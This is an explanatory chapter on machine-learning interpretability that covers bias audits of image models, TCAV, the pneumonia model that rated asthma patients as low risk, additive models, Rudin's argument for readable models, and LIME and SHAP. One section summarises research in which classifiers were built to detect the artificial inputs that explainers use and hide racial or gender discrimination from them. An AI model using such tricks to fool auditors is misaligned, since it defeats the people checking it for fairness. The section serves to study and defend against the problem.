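Other associations have no obvious source in a model's latest training data. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) examined image models that a user can direct to part of a picture with a phrase. Crime words drew the models towards Black faces more than words for occupations did. The effect was small, but it appeared in two sets of images. The words "criminal", "thief" and "terrorist" do not appear in any of the 2.3 million phrases used to train the released model to follow such directions, so the association probably came from an earlier stage of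 training.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's biases carry over when developers adapt it to a new task. *From Global to Local* (2025) reviews one study that found no effect and another that found an effect only when the new training data was scarce or itself biased. Auditing CLIP is therefore a poor substitute for testing a product built from it.

There is also new evidence that the way a picture presents a face can affect how a model describes it. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a portrait of an elderly man. The model described him correctly when the picture was upright, but as a very old proboscis monkey when it was turned by 90 degrees and as a gorilla at 180 degrees. The researchers think the model mistook his wrinkles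 for those of an ape. This is only one portrait, but the man's face was the same each time, so his appearance alone cannot explain the error. Google could have run a similar check by brightening Alciné's photos.

### Testing for a concept inside the model

Brightening a photo is easy, but nobody can change the skin tone in a photograph so cleanly. An alternative is to look for the concept in the model's activations. Been Kim and colleagues at Google published a method for this, testing with concept activation vectors or TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), two years after the labelling error. Its users can choose a concept after training and define it with examples. Had Google wanted to know whether underexposure pushed its model towards "gorilla", the test would have gone roughly like this:

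1. Collect underexposed photographs as examples of the concept, and other photographs for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that leads most directly from the comparison side to the concept side is the concept activation vector, v.
4. Take a new set of photographs of people. For each one, calculate whether the "gorilla" score would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v.
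5. Count the share of photographs for which it would rise. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with random pictures as the "concept". If the scores are similar, the result means nothing.

The calculation in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the activations that photograph x produces, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for "gorilla". The gradient ∇h lists how steeply that score rises with each activation. Imagine a layer with only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the score rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and falls by 1 per unit of the second, S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so this photograph counts as a rise. If 80 photographs out of 100 do, the TCAV score is 0.8.

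Steps 1 to 3 amount to training a probe. Step 4 makes TCAV more useful than a probe alone because it connects the concept to the output. The original method applies step 4 to pictures of the class in question, here gorillas, but for this error the relevant pictures are photographs of people. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts TCAV with methods that give each pixel a score. A heat map of one of Alciné's photos might have highlighted a face, but Google could not have learned from it whether the skin, the shadow or something else about the face caused the error.

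Google could have run the test for dark skin, underexposure and partly hidden faces, and compared the scores. A high score for underexposure and an unremarkable one for dark skin would have supported Zunger's explanation. The opposite result would have supported the former employees' account by suggesting that the error came from how the model represented dark-skinned people.

Choosing the examples is difficult. If the photographs of dark-skinned people are also darker overall, v will mix skin tone with exposure, and a high score that seems to be about skin will partly reflect lighting. To separate the two, Google would have needed portraits of different people in the same light and copies of the same portraits at different exposures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that helps by replacing the ordinary comparison pictures with a second concept.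 The paper also demonstrates that subtly altering the example images can make an irrelevant concept look important, or an important one look irrelevant. An outside auditor should therefore choose the examples independently of the company being audited.

Even a sound TCAV score shows only the proportion of photographs that would move towards "gorilla", not how far they would move, so a concept could score 1.0 and never change a label. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* improves on this with a version that averages the sizes of the effects. Both versions rely on very small changes to the actual activations, and the model may respond differently to large ones.

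Researchers can now make the larger change directly. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) describes finding features in CLIP (directions in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts) related to social groups, and weakening them while the model ran. At a strength of 0.6 on the image side, a measure of bias on FairFace fell from 18.8 to 14.2, while the score on a simple object-recognition test fell from 99.5 to 97.5. At full strength, the bias measure fell to 10.6, but the object-recognition score fell to 59.1. The features evidently carried information that CLIP also needed for other tasks.

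Google could not have used any of these methods to find out why its model represented people in this way. To test the former employees' explanation, it would have had to add photographs of Black people to the 2015 training collection, retrain the model and count the errors in each group. The company told The New York Times in 2023 that it had diversified its image datasets, but it has not published a before-and-after comparison.

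## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh were developing software to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. They found a dangerous error by reading one of their models. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die.

### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

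*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 features, such as age, heart rate and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

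One kind of model consisted of if-then rules. For example, a rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) rates patients as low risk if they are under 23 and their blood oxygen is above a certain level. Neither paper mentions the asthma rule. The account of it comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the original project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

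Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die if sent home, but only 5% die in intensive care (these numbers are invented). A model trained on hospital records correctly learns the 5% risk. If a hospital then sends asthma patients home because the model rates them as low risk, they lose the treatment that lowered their risk. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that a patient labelled low risk would have been given antibiotics to take at home and told to call the doctor if they didn't help. In the notation used earlier for interventions, the model estimated p(death | asthma), but the doctor needs p(death | asthma, do(send home)).

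None of the 46 features recorded whether a patient went to intensive care, so the model could not account for it. The explanation therefore rests on knowledge from outside this dataset. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Caruana co-wrote, presents the explanation more cautiously, as something researchers suspect.

Ordinary testing would not have caught the error. The project's doctors wanted to keep the death rate among patients labelled low risk to about 1% or less. Ambrosino and colleagues found a set of rules that met this standard on the test patients while labelling 35% of them low risk. But the test patients had all been in hospital too, so if intensive care saved an asthma patient whom the rules had labelled low risk, the label counted as correct. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying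 in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing this by sending patients home at random would have been unethical.

### Why the project set the neural network aside

According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the project's most accurate models. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients described above, the gap was only about 0.02, and Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

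The project still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the network almost certainly had too. The researchers knew how to fix that, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

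Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern. But it gives each feature a single weight, so a person could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

### One curve per feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. Its formula for the probability of death, p, is

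log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand side is the risk score, β₀ is a baseline, xⱼ is the value of feature j, and fⱼ is a curve showing how much that value adds to the score. The last sum covers pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. Each fⱼ can take almost any shape, unlike in logistic regression, where it is always a straight line. Training fits the single curves first and then searches for pairs that explain the remaining error. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of them combined age and cancer, because cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

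A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and looking at the height of the curve there. Heights above zero raise the risk and heights below zero lower it. The baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other values add nothing, the score is about −0.85 and the chance of death is about 30%.

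Suppose this patient also has asthma and the asthma term subtracts 0.5 (an invented figure). The predicted chance of death drops to 21%. A doctor who notices the negative term can set it to zero, which brings the prediction back to 30%, or make it positive. The other curves stay the same because the model only adds the terms together.

The doctor still has to decide how far above zero to set the term, which can't be determined from the hospital data. Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model is not a safe alternative. As Caruana and colleagues note, removing a feature can change the curves for features correlated with it, so the curve for a feature such as wheezing might come to include part of the misleading reduction in risk that the model had assigned to asthma.

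The additive models performed well compared with less readable ones. Random forests and LogitBoost in this table each combine many decision trees. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
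| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table leaves out the neural network from the 1990s, but the network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the additive models. Some of the additive models' advantage over logistic regression came from their smooth treatment of numbers such as age. When the researchers gave the additive model the age brackets and other ranges that doctors had drawn up for logistic regression, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

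The readmission model is much harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's risk. This makes a single prediction manageable, but a doctor who only looks at the top of each list could easily miss another rule like the asthma one.

### Other odd patterns

The pneumonia curves contained several more surprises. The explanations in this table are mostly guesses by Caruana and colleagues.

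| Pattern | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease lowers the risk | Earlier and more aggressive care, as with asthma |
| A history of chest pain lowers the risk | The same |
| Patients without a blood urea measurement have a lower risk | Doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy |
| No recorded heart rates between 40 and 120 | The database stored normal and missing values alike as 0 |
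| The risk jumps at age 67 | Retirement and changes in health insurance |
| The risk jumps again at 86 | Doctors treat the very old differently, or the model is wrong |
| The risk falls after 100 | Too few patients of that age |

Nobody on the original project had recognised the patterns for lung disease and chest pain, although their models had used the same patients. People can read a model and still miss some of its faults. The rule-based models in Cooper and colleagues' study had 204 rules on average, and the asthma rule probably stood out because any doctor would find it absurd. A false pattern that agreed with medical intuition would be much harder to spot.

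Some of these patterns also call for judgement. The missing blood test is a useful sign of health as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way. If they began to rely on the model instead of ordering the test, a missing test would become misleading.

Wang and colleagues built a program called GAM Changer that lets doctors correct such curves without writing code. A doctor can select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line across it or make it rise steadily. The program recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for all patients or for a subgroup such as women, and keeps a history so the doctor can undo changes.

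One physician used it on a model for deciding which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F (35.6°C). The physician removed the peak because there was no medical reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician also flattened a dip between 103°F and 104°F, worried that it would make feverish children look healthier than they were.

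The accuracy display can discourage good edits. If the test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, raising the predicted risk for asthma patients will probably make the model look less accurate, even though the edit makes it safer.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should use models of this kind for high-stakes decisions whenever they can. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that post hoc explanations are a poor substitute. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use it to make the predictions and wouldn't need the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and its users can't tell which cases those are.

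An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both factors are correlated with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions even though the model never uses race.

Rudin also calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least for tables of meaningful features. COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts, needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for

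- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The short model's form is also easier to fill in correctly. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms will contain at least one.

This comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. But she cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted new arrests about as well as readable models did.

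She offers a reason to expect the same elsewhere. She calls the group of models that predict about equally well the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model, although finding it may take a lot of computation and expert time.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. On the pneumonia data, the additive model would meet that standard, so the rule would forbid an opaque one. But the rule would not have stopped the Pittsburgh project from using its neural network on the dataset where it led by 0.86 to 0.77, since no readable model then matched it. The project rejected the network because of errors that its test scores could not show, and a rule that compares only test scores would miss those errors too.

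### Images and language

An additive model needs features that mean something on their own. A doctor can judge a curve for blood pressure, but not one for the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin accepts that readability is much harder to define for images, and points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, such a network might match its head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. People can see which parts the network matched, though not necessarily why it rated them as similar.

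Concept bottleneck models first predict a set of concepts that people have chosen, c = φ(x), and then compute the answer from those concepts alone, y = ψ(c). Training penalises mistakes in both steps. A model for chest X-rays might predict "fluid around the lung" and "enlarged heart" before it gives a diagnosis. If a doctor sees that the first concept is wrong, they can correct it and the diagnosis will change accordingly. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes how users can also add or remove concepts in ordinary language.

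An incomplete list of concepts can reduce accuracy. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the bottleneck may discard information the task requires.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the bottleneck can also let too much through, because a number that predicts a concept may carry other information. For example, the score for "fluid around the lung" might be 0.91 in scans from one hospital and 0.93 in scans from another, and the second step could use the difference to guess the diagnosis. The concepts would then not fully explain the model's accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty during training that pushes each number to keep only information relevant to its concept. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the numbers with a written caption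 and trains a separate classifier on the captions.

Researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core of language models, according to *From Found to Designed* (2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. It then placed a concept layer just before the step that scores possible words. Each word's score is a sum of contributions, much as in the pneumonia model, but here the contributions come from concepts, some of which have no human label. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

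Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The difference in computation could explain part of that gap, so the company's experiments on smaller models with and without the concept layer are better evidence of how much readability reduces performance. In those experiments, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as the researchers increased the computation a thousandfold.

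If this holds for the largest models, it removes much of the objection about accuracy. But the sum explains only the last step. The layers that determine which concepts are present still form an ordinary neural network, and nobody can read them the way a doctor can read the curve for age.

### Whether visible workings help people catch mistakes

Readable models are useful only if the people who read them notice what is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple model. Some could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. The predicted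 prices were almost always the same across groups, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely than others did, although most people would have done better copying the model's prices than adjusting them.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Seeing the weights often made people worse at correcting this mistake:

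| Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Worse at correcting the price |
| 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Worse |
| 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | Some people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

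Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The last experiment supports this because a simple warning removed the disadvantage.

The participants were members of the public pricing flats one at a time, a very different task from the Pittsburgh researchers' examination of the asthma rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, like the Pittsburgh researchers, benefited from being able to inspect the model itself. They saw from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and chose the unusual flats accordingly. A hospital would therefore do well to have doctors study and correct a model's curves before anyone uses it. On the ward, it may be better to ask doctors for their own estimate first and flag unusual patients than to show all the curves every time, but these experiments did not test doctors.

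## A wolf classifier that looked at snow, and the LIME and SHAP methods

Doctors could correct the pneumonia model because they could read its curves. A neural network that classifies photographs has nothing comparable to read, so its users need post hoc explanations. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, produce attributions, or scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and tried it on a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

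The researchers had planted this flaw by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations of an early layer. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

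### What the students believed

The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed them the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again.

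| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The flaw was also unusually easy to recognise because the classifier relied almost entirely on a single cue in a visible part of the picture. An ordinary model may combine dozens of weaker cues.

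In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier with an accidental flaw. They had trained it on a standard collection of online posts to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of the test posts right, but LIME gave high weights to words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% when the researchers tested it on websites about the two subjects.

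They trained a second version after deleting many such words. It scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). Crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts compared explanations of both versions, and most correctly picked the second, even though choosing by original test score would have meant picking the first.

### How LIME works

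LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It is local because it explains one prediction at a time, and model-agnostic because it only needs to query the model. For a photograph, the steps are:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. (For text, the parts are words.)
2. Make many copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
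3. Run the model on every copy and record its score for "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight that is higher the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the score from which patches are visible, and allow it to use only a few patches.
6. Highlight the patches that raise the score most in the simple model.

In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with g chosen from G

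where f is the original model, x is the photograph, and G is a set of simple models, usually linear ones. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which of its patches are visible. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

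Suppose a photograph has only two parts that matter, the snow and the animal's ears. The scores and weights here are invented.

| Visible parts | Wolf score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Snow | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Ears | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.95 | 1 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.278 and adds 0.533 for snow and 0.133 for ears. Snow has the larger weight, which correctly reflects that it is the main cue. The model predicts 0.944 for the whole photograph, slightly below the true score of 0.95, because a linear model cannot represent the small extra effect of snow and ears together.

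Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on review classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME identified more than 90% of those words. The researchers also described cases where it must fail. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", for example, hiding patches will not reveal the reason, since the remaining patches are sepia too. If a model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even near the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

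### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's users have to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and the choice can change the attributions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) replaced this choice with a rule from game theory and called the result SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what several players earn by cooperating, which is difficult because what one player adds can depend on who is already there. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in 2010, and many people adopted it after Lundberg and Lee published their paper and software.

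To apply the rule to a photograph, we add its parts one at a time and credit each with the change in the score. If snow comes first in the example above, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.80, a gain of 0.50, and the ears then add 0.15. If the ears come first, they add 0.10 and the snow adds 0.55. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so snow gets 0.525 and ears get 0.125. These add up to 0.65, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.95.

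The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The sum covers every group S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features it is always ½, so the calculation for snow is ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.525.

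Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the starting score add up to the model's actual score.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

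LIME's numbers in the example lack the first property, since they add up to 0.944 and not 0.95. But LIME's procedure can produce Shapley values if its weights change. The simple model must match the scores for the fully hidden and fully visible photographs exactly, and every other copy gets the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where M is the number of parts, k is the number visible, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. In the example, both copies with one visible part get a weight of ½, and the linear fit gives 0.525 for snow and 0.125 for ears. Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP.

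Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the score for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so Kernel SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Lundberg and Lee also developed shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

They tested whether people divide credit in the same way. In one study, 30 people learned that a sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1. People's answers in this study and a similar one agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This is evidence that the rule seems fair to people who already understand a model, but not that it helps them find an unknown fault.

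### How the baseline changes the answer

Removing the snow from a photograph means putting something else in its place. The replacement is part of the baseline, the input or set of inputs that SHAP compares with the actual one. The table below shows what could happen if the snow in the example were replaced with grey, grass or white paint, with the treatment of the ears unchanged. All the scores are again invented.

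| Replacement for snow | Neither | Snow only | Ears only | Both | Snow's attribution | Ears' attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.125 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| White paint | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

White paint resembles snow, so the score hardly changes and snow seems not to matter. The arithmetic is right in all three rows, but each row compares the snow with something different, and readers need to know what that is to interpret the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about Lundberg and Lee's proof, which shows that Shapley values are the only solution once v is fixed, but not which v to use.

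SHAP's baseline is usually an average over a set of real cases, often from the training data. This raises another problem when features are correlated. Suppose half the training photographs show wolves in snow and half show huskies on grass, and the model ignores the animal, scoring snow as 1 and grass as 0. With nothing visible, the average score is 0.5. If the wolf's ears are visible, one option is to fill in the background from any training photograph. The average then stays at 0.5, so snow gets all the credit.

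The other option is to fill it in only from photographs that also have wolf ears. All of these have snow, so seeing the ears raises the average to 1. Snow and ears now get 0.25 each, although the model never used the ears. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this second way, but for convenience they often calculate it as if the features were independent, which is the same as using the first. The first is better for showing which features a model uses, but it tests the model on combinations, such as a wolf on grass, that may never occur in its data.

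### Repeated runs and retrained models

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described it as fairly robust to this noise. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, found otherwise on a breast cancer dataset. They used LIME to explain the same prediction 100 times, with 1,000 artificial cases each time, and asked for the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

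Zhou and colleagues keep generating artificial cases until a statistical test indicates that another run would choose the same features. This can take a very long time if two features matter equally, so the procedure needs an upper limit. Users can also fix the random seed so that the software draws the same cases every time, which makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate. *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME and notes that, with some settings, runs can even produce conflicting explanations.

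More samples do not help when the model itself changes. Developers often retrain a model on the same data, and the new version may rely on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that SHAP's ranking of features was unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved, and checked by computer, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking based on a single model can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair of features) all at once.

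If income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, one lending model may rely mostly on income and an equally good one mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking of the features has to put income first for one model and second for the other. Rudin calls the set of such equally good models the Rashomon set.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced the share of rankings that flipped to below 1%. Interchangeable features then tie. The average is useful to someone who wants to know what the data supports, but less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models made the decision. Caraker and colleagues point out that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model, and that the instability comes from explaining just one of them.

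### A biased model that looked innocent

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs that often look different from real ones. Changing features independently might, for instance, produce a 19-year-old defendant with 30 years of previous convictions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest company could exploit this difference to hide bias. They built models that discriminated entirely by race or gender on real records but used a harmless feature when a record seemed artificial.

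They tested the idea on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities and loan applicants in Germany. The table gives the share of test cases in which the trick moved the top attribution away from race or gender when the model used one harmless feature as a decoy.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

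SHAP was harder to fool. With two decoys, the trick worked in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities, because SHAP spread the credit over several features and often still ranked race first. The models designed to fool SHAP were also worse at telling real records from artificial ones, so they matched the original discriminatory decisions in only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those designed to fool LIME always matched them.

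The experiment is a strong argument against letting a company prove its model is fair with a LIME or SHAP chart. The models still treated real people differently by race or gender, so an auditor who compared decisions for each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with faces, would have noticed the discrimination immediately. Using both methods also helps a little, since a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Researchers have also worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

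### When explanations contradict each other

Explanation methods can also disagree about models that were not designed to fool them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

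Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature. Their explanations differed more for a model that sorted news articles by topic than for models that used tables of data. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. But LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked features similarly for photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). Both ranked the same patches, already drawn around the objects, so they had far fewer features to rank than a method that scores every pixel. Two of the gradient methods, which score every pixel, had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

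LIME and SHAP sometimes seem to contradict each other only because they measure different things. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to an applicant's approval score for each 1,000 euros of income. The applicant earns 30,000 euros and the average applicant earns 40,000. LIME can give the slope, which is positive, so income seems to count in the applicant's favour. SHAP multiplies the slope by the difference from the average, 0.01 × (30 − 40), and gives income an attribution of −0.10. Both results are correct, because a higher income would raise the score and this applicant's income is below average.

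In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They picked Kernel SHAP two-thirds of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Of 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

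Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Someone who expected a wolf classifier to rely on the animal would prefer an explanation that highlighted the face, and would miss that the classifier relied on the snow. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

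### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more basic limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. Under certain conditions, these predictions are not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

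The conditions are:

- The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output for the baseline.
- It is linear, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and a gradient method called Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
- The question concerns changes to a feature within some range around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
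- The model could be any of a wide variety, including ones that behave in the suspected way near the case and differently further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The user knows nothing about the model's behaviour except the attribution.

Suppose the user wants to tell models whose output rises with income from models whose output falls. Specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the same for a falling one. The theorem states that

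specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any rule based only on the attribution. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

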